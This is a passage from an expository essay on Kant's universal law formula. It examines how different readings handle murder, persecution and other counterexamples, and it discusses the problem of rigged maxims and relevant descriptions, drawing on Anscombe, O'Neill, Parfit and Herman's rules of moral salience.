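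Kleingeld is also unwilling to rely on ideas from outside the universal law formula. Sven Nyholm argues that the maxim fails because a world of convenience killers would not preserve the humanity in each person, and Andrews Reath appeals to the killer's own autonomy. Kleingeld accepts that these arguments may show that Kant's ethics as a whole forbids murder, but they leave the impression that the universal law formula cannot do so alone, even though Kant recommends it above his other formulas for judging what to do.

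### Showing why violence is wrong

Herman thought that applying the test should give the right verdict and also show what is wrong with the maxims that fail. Murder is a good test case because we already know that it is wrong and roughly why.

The practical reading handles such maxims badly. Because it picks out acts that work only as exceptions, it makes the wrong a kind of unfairness, in which the agent takes advantage of everyone else's restraint. This fits false promises and cheating, but *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* objects that unfairness "simply does not seem to be" the wrong in killing someone.

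Herman's own account starts from what a person needs in order to act for reasons of his own. She distinguishes two kinds of violence:

- **Coercive violence** tries to control what the victim wills, as when a robber threatens to shoot. In a world where everyone used it routinely, nobody could reliably act for their own reasons. Herman therefore treats it as a contradiction in conception, like deception.
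- **Non-coercive violence** stops the victim from doing what he wills without trying to take over his will. A killer who simply removes someone from his path is an example. Herman treats this as a contradiction in the will, because a functioning body is a condition of acting effectively.

In both cases the agent fails to give rational agency its proper value, which is why Herman thinks the act is wrong. This failure is closer to what we object to in murder than unfairness is.

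*Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* raises several difficulties for the division. Herman groups a robber who holds a gun to someone's head with a man who makes a false promise, although the threat of violence seems to be what makes the robber worse. Philosophers usually think that the duties from the first stage of the test are more stringent. If so, threatening to kill a person is worse than killing him without a threat, merely because the threat is manipulative. Otherwise, it is hard to see what purpose the distinction serves. Herman also narrows the duty to help others to essential needs. This makes the duty more serious, and so easier to class with the duty not to kill, but it leaves no obvious place for ordinary small kindnesses.

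The paper's remedy is to move the boundary of strict duty. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that a person who kills or mutilates himself deprives himself of the powers he needs to act at all, including morally. Killing someone else seems wrong for the same reason. If a working body is as basic a condition of agency as freedom from other people's control, then both kinds of violence breach the same kind of strict duty.

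This is simpler than Herman's account and better explains what is wrong with violence. But Kant's later argument against suicide concerns a person's capacity for rational self-control, and he does not ask there what would happen if everyone did the same. Someone who wants the universal law test itself to condemn murder still needs to find the contradiction.

### Purposes that survive universal imitation

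The practical reading has most difficulty with the maxims of agents who want an immediate result and do not mind what happens afterwards. Besides killing out of hatred, Korsgaard mentions killing for revenge. The avenger does not want to keep anything, so the argument from security does not apply to him. She also concedes that the reading does not rule out suicide to escape misery, because a miserable person would escape it just as well if every miserable person did the same.

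Alasdair MacIntyre gave another example in *After Virtue* (1981), the maxim of persecuting everyone who holds false religious beliefs. Suppose the persecutor's purpose is to stamp out error. If everyone persecutes people whose beliefs *are* false, and his own are true, his neighbours will all be on his side. In practice, people would persecute those they *take* to be in error, so some would persecute him. Whether this frustrates his purpose depends on the size of his church. If it includes most of the population, it will probably stamp out its rivals anyway, but if it is small, his own faith may be the first to disappear. The persecution is equally wrong in both cases, so the practical reading cannot identify what is wrong with it. And if he wants only to see some heretics punished, universal persecution does not frustrate his purpose in either case.

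The second stage of the test is more promising. Korsgaard held that every will has among its purposes the freedom to take up new ends. A persecutor who wills universal persecution wills a world in which he could not safely change his religion. He may reply that nobody should be free to adopt a false religion. To answer him, a Kantian has to show that the persecutor wants this freedom whether or not he admits it.

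Korsgaard does not think these cases count heavily against Kant. She describes them as cases of a diseased purpose, where something has gone wrong inside the agent, and contrasts them with the selfish pursuit of an ordinary purpose. She thinks Kant's test best fits the temptation most people face, which is to make an exception of oneself. For the other cases she turns to the humanity formula, Kant's requirement to treat persons always as ends and never merely as means, which easily condemns revenge killing. Forschler calls this clearly inadequate for what is supposed to be the supreme principle of morality. His argument is stronger, because a supreme principle has to cover hatred even if hatred is unusual. Korsgaard's remarks may still be a fair account of what the test is good at.

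Forschler also questions the restriction that causes the trouble, which is the test's focus on the purpose stated in the maxim. Kant's man who never helps anyone would, under his own law, lose help with his *other* purposes, and Forschler thinks we should look for conflicts of this kind from the start. The test would then rule out the maxim of an avenger who has other purposes, but not of one who wants only revenge. Forschler believes, but does not try to prove, that no rational agent can have just one purpose. If he is right, no rational avenger could escape the test in this way.

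### Harms that vanish when everyone joins in

Forschler describes maxims that are harmful when only some people act on them but harmless when everyone does. His simplest example, from Russell Hardin, is "I will drive on the left side of the road, to arrive safely." If everyone drove on the left, they would be as safe as people are in Britain. But a person who follows this maxim in France, where everyone else drives on the right, will probably kill somebody.

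Forschler's other examples are absolute pacifism and what he calls divisible helping. The pacifist refrains from all violence to promote peace, and if everyone did so there would be peace. When others are violent, his refusal to resist may help them. The divisible helper works out how much help a group of people needs, divides it by the number who could give it, and gives exactly his share. Suppose a village needs 2,000 sandbags to stay dry and has twenty able adults. If each fills a hundred, the village has enough. If only five turn up and each stops at a hundred, it is 1,500 bags short.

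Forschler thinks these cases expose a mistake in the way Kant's formula universalizes. We want to know whether it is rational to do A in circumstances C. But when we apply the formula, we consider whether it would be rational to do A in C if everyone else were also going to act on the same maxim. The answer in one situation need not hold in the other. Forschler compares the mistake to the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole is true of each part. He would replace the formula with a different kind of universality.

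Kantians have told him that these are not real maxims, or that only a fool would adopt them. He answers that the maxims have the required form, and that if a rule passes the formula but fails by common sense, common sense is the stricter standard.

A better reply to the case of the driver is that he wants to arrive safely, and driving into oncoming traffic is no way to do it. He therefore violates Kant's principle about willing the means to one's ends before we even apply the universal law test. The reply also covers many pacifists, if they want peace. But it depends on the agent's purpose. An Englishman in Calais might drive on the left to save himself the trouble of getting used to the right, and be willing to take the risk. His plan serves that purpose unless he meets oncoming traffic, and it would serve it perfectly if everyone drove on the left, so his maxim passes even though what he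 does is appalling.

One might add the missing fact to his maxim, making it "where the traffic keeps right, I will drive on the left". If everyone acted on this, there would soon be no places where the traffic kept right, and nobody could act on the maxim any more. It therefore fails the requirement that people must still be able to act on a maxim once it is a law. However, he drives on the left only from habit, so the rule of the road is no part of his *reason*, and we have added the wording that makes his maxim fail.

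Divisible helping is less clearly a false positive. Some people think that a person who has done a fair share has done enough, even if others have not, so they will not consider the case a counterexample. A reader who imagines the five villagers going home probably will consider it one.

### Murder by dice

Forschler's other type of counterexample concerns purposes that become less likely to succeed but not impossible. A man resolves to roll six dice every morning. If they all come up six, he will kill one person that day, provided he expects some advantage from it.

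The chance of six sixes is 1 in 46,656, so he can expect to kill about once in 128 years. If everyone followed his maxim, a town of 46,656 people would have at most about one murder a day. Each person's risk would be about 0.8% a year, and roughly two-thirds of people would go fifty years without being murdered in this way. The town would be a horrifying place to live, but most people would still achieve most of what they set out to do, and the killer would usually get his advantage, so his purpose does not fail on the practical reading.

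Forschler argues that the test looked stronger than it is because philosophers chose convenient maxims. Even a false promise could succeed in a world of false promisers, because a cosmic ray might strike the lender's brain and make him believe it. Counting on this would be irrational, but only because it is improbable. He also argues that the dice example matters in practice. People who do diffuse or unlikely harm to the environment for a small gain act on maxims of the same form, and they achieve many of their purposes even though many others do the same.

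A defender of the practical reading can dismiss a means that needs a cosmic ray, because it is no more useful than one that works only on credulous lenders. He cannot dismiss the dice in the same way. If he says that a risk of 0.8% a year is enough to make a maxim fail, he may also have to condemn driving, which most of us think is permissible. When everyone drives, each person becomes slightly less likely to live to complete his plans.

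Herman's argument handles this case better because it does not depend on my odds of survival. She says that I must will that others treat my existence as a limit on what they may do. A neighbour who will kill me if his dice come up six does not treat it that way, even if they never do. The man who rolls the dice can object that he only needs to stay alive, and that good odds are enough for him. A central point of dispute is therefore whether every rational will must demand the respect Herman describes. Here the argument also comes closest to assuming what it should prove, since a will that demands such respect is already close to being a moral one.

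### What each reading catches

The table applies the readings to six maxims from this section. Some results follow from a reading, but its defenders have not stated them. For Herman, the table combines the two stages of the test.

| Reading | Maxims that fail | Maxims that fail given a further premise | Maxims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | False promise | None | Killing a rival, killing from hatred, persecution, dice, left-hand driving |
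| Teleological (Paton) | None | False promise, killing a rival, killing from hatred, persecution, dice, *if a rational will aims at a harmony of human purposes* | Left-hand driving |
| Practical (Korsgaard) | False promise | Killing a rival, *if the killer wants the job securely*; persecution, *if the persecutor's side would lose* | Killing from hatred, dice, left-hand driving |
| Volitional (Kleingeld) | False promise | Killing a rival, killing from hatred, dice, *if the agent's real maxim is to put his interests above everyone else's* | Persecution by a sincere believer, left-hand driving |
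| Herman | None | False promise, killing a rival, killing from hatred, persecution, dice, *if every rational will must will the conditions of its own agency as she describes them* | Left-hand driving |

Left-hand driving passes on every reading because nothing is wrong with a world in which everyone drives on the left, so a better account of contradiction cannot make it fail. A better account might help with the violent maxims, but the two readings on which they all fail rely on premises about what a rational will must want, and a man who kills from hatred would probably dispute those premises.

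## One act, many descriptions, and how a maxim can be rigged

A man who kills from hatred can describe his plan truthfully and still pass the universal law test. Most wrongdoers would pass more easily, because they could choose which true description of the act to put in the maxim. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding which description belongs there the "problem of relevant descriptions". A maxim is rigged when someone adds, changes or omits details so that a forbidden act will pass.

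### Anscombe's objection

The problem owes its fame to two sentences in *Modern Moral Philosophy* by the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958). Kant's convictions about lying were so strict, she writes, that he never thought of describing a lie as anything but just a lie, for example as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". She calls his rule about maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description".

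Kant notoriously thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. The lie looks bad if we test the maxim "I will lie when that suits me", but it has a better chance of passing if we test "I will lie to a would-be murderer in order to save the person he is looking for". Someone who told this lie would naturally describe it in the second way and would think the first description missed the point, so the longer maxim is not a trick. We therefore cannot solve the problem by telling people to keep their maxims short.

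Anscombe makes the same complaint about Mill. As she reads him, we must follow a principle based on utility if it is the only one that covers our action, and we calculate the consequences of the particular case only when no principle covers it or several conflict. She answers that we can describe nearly any action so that several principles cover it, even murder and theft, which Mill apparently never thought of describing as anything else.

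Her remarks on debt in the same paper suggest why nobody can list all the descriptions in advance. Suppose a grocer has potatoes carted to my house and leaves them there. In normal circumstances, he has then supplied me with potatoes, so I owe him money, and if I avoid paying I am a "bilker". Each description depends on the facts before it, but in unusual circumstances it may not follow from them. If the potatoes were a wedding present, for example, I owe him nothing. Anscombe thinks no theory can provide for every such circumstance, because we can always imagine another. A person who wants to add another clause to his maxim can therefore always find one.

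### Many principles for one act

In *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, O'Neill (2004) discusses an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is moving his arm up and down. In doing so he is pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are true, but they differ greatly in moral significance.

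Suppose the man works for the household. The same arm movement can pass or fail the test, depending on how his maxim describes it. He might offer the maxim "When the cistern is low, I will pump water, in order to earn my wage", which everyone can act on. He might instead offer "When someone bribes me, I will poison the water I pump, in order to get the bribe." This fails because if every hired man acted on it, no household would let a hired man near its water, and nobody would bother to bribe one.

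O'Neill had stated the difficulty in general form in *Acting on Principle*. Its second chapter, *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2013) in the reissued edition, starts from the fact that a universality test assesses principles, while people want help in choosing acts. A principle covers an act if it combines at least one true description of the act with at least one true description of the agent. Since indefinitely many descriptions are true of any act and of any agent, each act falls under indefinitely many principles, so we can't simply test one principle and apply the result to the act.

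The number of principles grows quickly. If there are ten facts about the act and ten about the agent, and a description can mention one or more of them, there are 1,023 ways to describe each, which makes 1,046,529 principles. O'Neill points out that the test can guide action directly only if all the principles that cover an act pass or all of them fail. Otherwise we need a method for choosing one description of the agent and one of the act, which the test does not supply.

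O'Neill thinks that every theory that sets a condition on principles and claims to guide action has this problem. In her later essay she uses this point against Anscombe, who believed that an ethics based on divine law or on Aristotle could avoid it. Anscombe's list of acts that are forbidden whatever the consequences includes treachery and choosing to kill the innocent. But we have to recognise an act as treachery before we can apply the prohibition. A woman who hides her brother from the army is both betraying her country and keeping faith with her family. O'Neill mentions disputes over abortion and civil war, in which the parties disagree about which description matters.

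Anscombe suggested in *Intention* that, from all the true statements about what a person is doing, we might select the one that would immediately come to mind when telling someone who could not see. O'Neill replies that several might come to mind, or the wrong one. The suggestion is even less useful to an agent judging his own plans, because the description that comes to his mind may be the one he finds most comfortable.

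O'Neill is right that other theories share the problem, but Kant's test is more exposed to it than an ordinary prohibition. A rule against stealing also forbids stealing on a Tuesday, and adding more true details never takes the act outside the rule. But to apply Kant's test, we take the maxim as worded and ask what would happen if everyone acted on it. Adding a detail shrinks the group of people the law covers, and if the group becomes small enough, a maxim that used to fail will pass.

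### One passing description, or all of them?

We might do without a method of selection by counting an act as permissible if at least one true description of it yields a maxim that passes. Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, find versions of this proposal in the work of Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm. The proposal has some appeal because it lets us say that a selfish man who pays his debts does nothing impermissible, since he could have paid them on a better maxim.

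Almost any act can be described by a maxim that passes the test. A burglar can describe his burglary in so much detail that the description fits nothing else anyone will ever do. The corresponding law then requires nothing of other people, so they behave in the imagined world just as they do in ours. A burglary that would succeed in our world would therefore succeed in the imagined one too, and passing the test shows only that the plan will work.

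The opposite proposal is that an act is permissible only if every true description of it yields a maxim that passes. A woman who goes to her kitchen at eight o'clock to make toast for breakfast would then be acting wrongly, because if everyone who wanted breakfast went to that kitchen at eight, hardly anyone could use the toaster. Every act takes place somewhere and at some time, so we can produce a failing description like this for almost any act, including staying in her own bed, and the proposal would forbid almost everything.

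We also can't count descriptions and go with the majority, because there is no limit to the number that pass or the number that fail. We can lengthen any description of either kind by adding that it is windy or that the agent has eaten an apple. Someone has to decide which descriptions count, and if the person applying the test is free to decide, he can pick the one that suits him.

### False promises on August Tuesdays

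In *Kant's Ethical Thought*, Allen Wood gives an example of a rigged maxim in which a man who needs money resolves to make a lying promise to Hildreth Milton Flitcraft on Tuesday 21 August. Kant's borrower fails the test because universal false promising would destroy trust in promises. But if everyone who needed money lied only to Flitcraft, and only on that day, it is hard to see why anyone would stop lending.

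Some invented figures show how the narrowing works. Suppose a country's lenders make a million loans a year, spread evenly over the days, and 30% of the loans go to people who are ready to promise falsely. Suppose also that lenders stop trusting promises if more than 1% of loans go unpaid because of false promises. The table shows the yearly default rate when everyone who is ready to lie does so under a given condition, assuming nobody changes the day they borrow.

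| Condition in the maxim | Share of the year's loans it covers | Loans unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever I need money | 100% | 30% |
| On a Tuesday | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| In August | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| On a Tuesday in August (five of them) | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| On one particular day | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The default rate is the share of applicants who are ready to lie multiplied by the share of loans that the condition covers. To keep the rate below 1%, the liar needs a condition that covers less than one thirtieth of the loans, or about twelve days a year. "On a Tuesday" and "in August" are each too broad, but "on a Tuesday in August" is narrow enough. Adding the condition changes neither the promise nor the harm to a lender who is deceived.

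If a maxim of lying for money on twelve days of the year passes the test, so does a maxim that covers the next twelve, and thirty-one such maxims cover the whole year. A liar who adopts all of them may lie whenever he needs money, even though the single maxim of lying whenever he needs money fails. Each narrow maxim passes only because it is tested separately.

### What the lenders would know

McCarty replies that the example fails to account for what it means for a maxim to be a universal law. If everyone acts on the maxim, Flitcraft has it too. He knows what he would do on 21 August if he were short of money, so he knows what his visitors are about to do and will be wary of lending that day.

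A lender who knows the law considers the risk that the applicant in front of him is lying, not the 0.4% of the year's loans that will go unpaid. On a Tuesday in August, 30% of applicants are lying, which is thirty times what he will tolerate, so he closes his office on those five days. Honest borrowers come back on Wednesday, and the liar gets nothing. The liar's purpose fails under his own law, just as it would have if his maxim had not mentioned the date.

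The reply also improves one of Kant's own arguments. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant considers a man who holds a deposit that nobody can prove was made, and asks whether a law could allow everyone to deny such deposits. He answers that there would then be no deposits. This goes too far, because people could still deposit money and insist on a receipt. But if they all knew the law, they would insist on one, and soon nobody would make the unprovable deposits that the man wanted to keep. Kant's maxim covers only unprovable deposits, so it is narrower than "keep what people entrust to me", but it still fails because depositors can see whether they have a receipt.

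The reply also depends on lenders being able to see what day it is, and a liar can easily choose a condition they cannot see. Let his maxim be "When I need money and dreamed of the sea last night, I will make a false promise, in order to get the money." Suppose one applicant in a hundred has had such a dream. Then 0.3% of loans go unpaid, spread evenly over the year. The lenders know the law, but they cannot tell which applicants it applies to. They could ask each one what he dreamed, but a man willing to lie about repaying a loan will also lie about his dream. A lender who refused everyone would lose a good business to avoid a small loss, which he could cover by charging about 0.3% more. So lending continues, and the liar gets his money.

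McCarty could object that the dream has nothing to do with why the man lies. That is true, but neither does the date. This objection also differs from the publicity reply because it concerns the man's reasons, while the publicity reply was supposed to work even if we took his maxim as he stated it.

Some hidden conditions are ordinary. Parfit (2004), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, observes that few liars act on the maxim "Always lie". Most lie when they expect to benefit, and a listener often cannot tell when that is. Parfit argues that even if everyone acted on this maxim, most statements would be true, because telling the truth is usually in the speaker's interest. People would know this, so they would still believe some lies. However, he says that promising might not exist if everyone thought it permissible to make false promises whenever it was convenient. He therefore accepts Kant's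 best example when the maxim is worded broadly. A hidden condition lets the liar's maxim pass the test because it leaves the practice of promising nearly intact.

The publicity reply can also make good maxims fail. If rigged maxims fail because everyone would know about them, everyone must know about good maxims too, and some good acts depend on surprise. Parfit imagines a German civilian during the Second World War whose maxim is to lie to the police when this could help Jews to escape. The lies work because the police expect people like him to tell the truth. If all Germans had been known to think such lies permissible, the police might have stopped believing civilians, and nobody could have saved anyone by lying. On the practical reading, the rescuer's maxim then fails for the same reason as that of Flitcraft's visitor. Parfit also mentions Herman's example of surprise parties, which people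 would start to expect if everyone gave them.

McCarty might look for a way to keep the police ignorant of the law while informing the lenders. But both conditions describe the situation in which the agent lies, and in both cases the person he deceives would take precautions if he knew. The important difference is what the two liars want to achieve, and making the law public does not reveal it.

### The woman in white

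Parfit's best-known rigged maxim relies on rare details rather than the victim's name or a date. *On What Matters*, as quoted in *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), describes a thief who steals a wallet from a woman in white who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. His maxim is to do precisely this whenever he can. Anyone else is very unlikely ever to have the chance, so making the maxim universal would change practically nothing. The thief can therefore rationally will that it be universal, and Kant's formula mistakenly permits the theft. Parfit calls this the Rarity Objection.

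Few thieves have maxims like this, but Parfit stipulates that this one, a "whimsical kleptomaniac", really acts on it. He would have left the wallet alone if the woman had been eating cherries. This makes the case harder to dismiss than Wood's, where we can suspect the man who names Flitcraft of disguising an ordinary swindle. Sarkar explains in *Universal Law* that Parfit uses the objection to question whether Kant's notion of a maxim is viable, and that he offers a version of the formula that does without maxims.

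McCarty's reply does not help much here, because the woman's knowing the law makes the thief's plan harder but not pointless. If she knows it, she may put her wallet away before she turns to the last page, or finish the strawberries first, and some thieves will get nothing. But people who know about theft still get robbed. A false promise cannot succeed without the lender's agreement, whereas a thief needs only to be quick, strong or out of sight.

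The narrow wording also defeats Kant's usual argument against theft. In his lectures on ethics, which Parfit quotes, Kant says that if stealing were a general rule there would be an end of "mine and thine", because a third person would take from me whatever I had taken from another. Parfit replies that even if everyone acted on the plain maxim of stealing when it benefits the thief, some property would remain and some thefts would succeed. Still, a thief with that maxim has to fear for his own goods. The kleptomaniac can go on stealing in the way he likes and loses nothing under his law unless he happens to dress in white, buy strawberries and reach the end of Spinoza.

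This also means that the kleptomaniac's maxim will probably pass the second stage of the test. The man who never helps anyone cannot will his law because he may one day need help, but the kleptomaniac can be practically certain that his law will never harm him, however much he values his future purposes.

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit says that Kant's formula works best when many people could act on the maxim, each act has similar effects however many people do it, and the burdens fall more or less evenly. Overfishing and pollution meet these conditions, and Parfit thinks Kant's formula handles them better than most rival principles, because one person's contribution may be too small for anyone to notice. A maxim rigged by narrowing fails the first condition, since hardly anyone can act on it.

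A maxim that applies to very few people is not necessarily rigged. A doctor may resolve that if she is the only doctor on an aeroplane and a passenger stops breathing, she will treat him, even if she has had two glasses of wine. Very few people will ever be in her position, but she includes these details because they make her decision difficult, not to rig the test. A rule against maxims that apply to only a few people would exclude some of the cases in which a person most needs guidance.

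### Leaving details out

A maxim can also be rigged by leaving something out. Kant's borrower might say, "When I am short of money, I will ask someone for a loan, in order to get the money." This is true, and everyone can act on it, as people do every day. He has left out only that he cannot repay. The man at the pump does the same when he says that he is pumping water for a wage.

Vagueness works in a similar way. If the borrower's maxim is "When money is tight, I will do what I have to, in order to get by", we cannot work out what happens when everyone acts on it, as we could with a narrow maxim. Some people might take a second job, and others might rob their neighbours. The maxim does not pass or fail until someone specifies what people in the imagined world do, and the borrower has a motive to choose an answer that lets it pass.

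The borrower can hide his lie by leaving it out of his maxim, but requiring him to include every true detail would create another problem. A complete description of his act would include the date, the lender's name and the weather, so it would fit only this one loan. His maxim would then pass for the same reason the burglar's did, because it covered nobody else. Even an honest agent therefore has to decide how much detail to include.

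Critics of an act can redescribe it to their advantage, just as the person acting can. Parfit considers a man who treats women as inferior and can happily will that all men do the same. If we reword his maxim as treating members of *the opposite sex* as inferior, he must also will that women treat men that way. Similarly, if we say that the rich give nothing to people in the opposite financial position, the rich must will that the poor give nothing to them. Parfit doubts that these changes achieve much. Men have more power, so the man might accept the wider law, and the poor have nothing to give.

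These cases show a limit to Anscombe's objection. Rewording a maxim changes the verdict only if it changes what would happen in the imagined world, particularly to the agent and his purpose. The rich man's maxim passes under either wording because he is safe either way. Here the test itself is at fault, and even a perfect description of the maxim would not correct it.

### Banning names and dates

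The most popular formal remedy is to keep certain kinds of words out of maxims, as Perkins does with names, dates, times and places in *Formulating Maxims*. His ban, which solved the tennis player's case, also applies to rigged maxims, although he claims only that it removes some of the false results. Under the ban, the liar must leave out Flitcraft and Tuesday, and his maxim becomes an ordinary maxim of false promising.

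McCarty has a separate argument against putting the agent's own identity into a maxim. It responds to an example by the Kant scholar Paul Guyer (2007), in which a red-haired man named Ignatz MacGillicuddy resolves to rob banks northeast of his house on Thursdays if he is red-haired and has that name. McCarty argues that a condition in a maxim should distinguish occasions when a person will act from occasions when he won't. MacGillicuddy is always MacGillicuddy, so this condition rules out no occasions, just as the condition "if a = a" would rule out none.

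McCarty's argument would also remove conditions that belong in a maxim. Suppose a woman has an inherited blood disorder and cannot safely give blood. Her maxim is "Since I have this disorder, I will not give blood, in order to protect my health." The condition is always true of her, so by McCarty's reasoning we should remove it, which leaves "I will not give blood, in order to protect my health." If everyone acted on that, hospitals would have no blood, and she is more likely than most people to need it. Her harmless maxim now fails the test because we removed a permanent fact that was her whole reason for acting. McCarty needs a reason to discard MacGillicuddy's name but keep the woman's disorder, and it can't be permanence, since both are permanent.

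A simpler weakness of a ban on names is that a description can also single out one person. Suppose each of a series of yes-or-no facts is true of half the population and independent of the rest. Sixteen such facts divide people into 65,536 groups, enough to identify a typical resident of a town of 60,000. Thirty-three divide them into about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. The liar can replace "Flitcraft" with "a left-handed lender who keeps bees, plays the cello and grew up by a canal", and keep adding details in general terms until the description fits only Flitcraft. Parfit's woman in white shows that a few unusual facts may be enough.

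The word "I" works differently. If a borrower says "I may lie because it is *I* who need the money", the universal version lets each person lie when he is the one who needs the money, and that covers every borrower in the country. Turning a maxim into a law therefore removes an exception based on being oneself, but not one based on a description such as "left-handed and fond of bees". So someone who wants to make an exception for himself has to find a description that happens to fit only him, which he can always do.

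Perkins's instruction to replace a name with the condition that made it matter allows a more realistic swindle. The liar may have picked Flitcraft because Flitcraft's wife has just died and he is signing whatever people put in front of him. The replacement maxim is "When I need money and know a lender who is too distressed to think clearly, I will make him a false promise, in order to get the money." It contains no names or dates, and the condition is what makes the plan work. McCarty can tell the widower about the law, but a man in that state may not act on what he knows. There will also be other newly bereaved lenders to deceive next year. The maxim may well pass the test, though it is worse than the one we started with.

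Some Kantians go beyond banning particular words and require maxims to be very general. Hoesch and Sticker argue that this leads to the opposite error. Take the maxim "Keep your promises to friends." If it has no exceptions, a man who has promised a friend money for luxuries must hand it over even when he owes the same money to a creditor in need. I might be that creditor one day, so I cannot rationally will the maxim as a law. If the maxim has an unstated exception for cases where something else of moral importance is at stake, it gives the man no guidance, because his debt makes this such a case. They conclude that most general maxims either do not apply to the case at hand or fail the test. A maxim therefore has to be specific enough for someone to will it, while still being general enough to exclude the strawberries.

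We cannot find that level by counting a maxim's words or sorting them into kinds. The doctor's maxim and the kleptomaniac's are about equally detailed, neither names the person it affects, and both will rarely apply. We accept the doctor's details and reject the kleptomaniac's because only the doctor's bear on what the agent should do. Philosophers have looked for the source of that judgement in moral education, the agent's actual reasons and other moral principles. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* warns that if we must know which facts are morally relevant before we can apply Kant's formula, then the source of that knowledge is more fundamental than the formula.

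## Herman's rules of moral salience

The doctor on the aeroplane knows that her two glasses of wine belong in her maxim and that the colour of her seat does not. She can't have learned this from the universal law test, because she needs to know it before she has a maxim to test. In "The Practice of Moral Judgment", a 1985 article that shares its title with her 1993 book, Barbara Herman argues that people acquire this knowledge through their upbringing. By the time they test a maxim, they have learned to notice certain features of an act, such as that it deceives or hurts somebody, and to think that such an act needs a justification. Herman calls what they have learned "rules of moral salience".

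### What an agent sees before the test

A landlord who is about to show a flat considers painting over the damp on the bedroom wall. He could describe this as getting the flat ready. But if he has had a normal upbringing, he will also see, without applying any test, that he would be deceiving his visitors.

Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives each of Herman's rules the form "x is morally salient", where x is a feature such as lying, stealing or helping. People usually learn the rules in childhood. For example, a father whose son has hidden a broken cup may ask the boy how his grandmother felt when she found it. After enough of these conversations, the boy notices for himself when he is about to hide something from someone. Herman calls the result an awareness of "moral danger". In passages that O'Neill quotes, Herman denies that people learn the rules as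 information or as instructions for a particular activity, such as using a saw.

The rules are not duties. The landlord's training tells him that he should not deceive people without a justification, but it leaves open whether he has one. A woman who tells her husband she is working late when she is planning his birthday party deceives him, but she has a good justification. Herman leaves such exceptions out of the rules because she thinks rules that guide attention have to be simple.

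The rules supply the terms in which an agent writes the maxim he tests. A landlord who hasn't learned them might test "When I am showing a flat, I will paint the walls first, in order to let it." Everyone can act on that maxim. If he has learned them, he tests "When a flat has damp, I will hide it from visitors, in order to let it." If every landlord acted on this maxim, visitors would distrust fresh paint and check the walls, so hiding the damp would no longer help him let the flat. Both maxims accurately describe his plan, but he discovers the contradiction only if he has learned to recognise the deception.

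Herman also thinks the rules help people understand why a hard case is hard. Someone with this training who lies to Kant's would-be murderer notices that he is both lying and saving a life, and puts both facts in his maxim.

### The promise to Flitcraft

The rules also deal with maxims that contain too much detail. Take the man who resolves to make a lying promise to Hildreth Milton Flitcraft on a Tuesday in August, and give him the other details that a liar might add. Someone with an ordinary moral education would probably sort them like this:

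| Detail | In the maxim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He needs money | Yes | This is why he makes the promise |
| He knows he cannot repay | Yes | This makes the promise a deception |
| It is a Tuesday in August | No | The lender loses as much on any other day |
| The lender is called Flitcraft | No | The lie would wrong any other lender in the same way |
| He dreamed of the sea last night | No | The dream makes no difference to the lender |
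| The lender's wife has just died | Yes | The lender is less able to protect himself |

Removing the date, the name and the dream from the liar's maxim leaves Kant's original maxim of false promising, which fails the universal law test. The dream defeated McCarty's reply about publicity, but Herman's rules exclude it because dreaming of the sea has no bearing on what the liar does to the lender.

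Keeping the bereavement in the maxim is riskier for a defender of the test, since lies to distressed lenders may still work even if everyone tells them. The defender has a better chance at the second stage of the test, because almost anyone, including the liar, may one day be too distressed to read what they are signing. The liar would therefore have difficulty willing a law that lets people cheat him in that state, whereas he has nothing to fear from a law about lying to Flitcraft. The rules help here because the details they leave in the maxim describe a situation the liar might find himself in.

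### Features that no list covers

Particularists believe that moral judgement depends on seeing what each situation calls for, and that general principles cannot do this for us. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) discusses an argument by the particularist Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence. If the court convicted an innocent person, however, punishing them is wrong too. Each new fact reverses the verdict, and Dancy objects that the categorical imperative does not test whether a consideration is morally relevant. A jailer can use it to assess a maxim about lawful punishment, but not to discover that he should ask whether the prisoner is guilty.

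Herman can accept all of this, since it is her reason for adding the rules. Tsu argues that the rules also fail, because people can learn only a finite number of them, while any feature may matter in the right circumstances. Nobody grows up with a rule about shoelaces or Tuesdays, but the colour of your shoelaces matters if you have promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones on a date. Similarly, it matters that today is Tuesday if today is the funeral of a friend who died saving your life.

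Herman could answer that promises are on her list, and that anyone who takes promises seriously will pay attention to what they promised. Tsu replies that a man committed to keeping promises may still forget the shoelaces after a long day's work, so having the rule does not guarantee that he will see what matters. But this shows only that people sometimes fail to apply a rule they have, not that Herman's list is incomplete. To refute her, Tsu needs a feature that matters but has no connection with anything on the list. The shoelaces are connected with the list through a promise, and the funeral through gratitude.

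Tsu also points out that the rules have exceptions. Causing pain is not especially salient when a nurse takes blood, and neither is lying in a game of bluffing. Tsu argues that if the rules pick out features that do not matter, they may produce "moral hallucination" rather than moral perception. Herman called the rules the structure of moral sensitivity in *The Practice of Moral Judgment*. Tsu thinks this is an exaggeration if the rules merely summarise what we usually find important.

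The exceptions barely weaken Herman's use of the rules. Suppose the nurse includes the pain in her maxim: "When a patient needs a blood test, I will cause him a little pain by taking blood, in order to find out what is wrong." The maxim still passes easily, since everyone can act on it and patients want the results. Mentioning the pain doesn't narrow the law, because taking blood nearly always hurts a little. An unnecessary warning makes the nurse think for a moment, which is less serious than letting the landlord's maxim pass for lack of a warning.

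Tsu's own account comes from John McDowell, who thinks that we see what is salient because we share a form of life, and that the salient features may have nothing in common that we could state in non-moral terms. This may well be how moral perception works, but it is less helpful to an agent who is trying to write a maxim, because he cannot check a description against a form of life as he can against a rule about deception.

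### Where the rules get their authority

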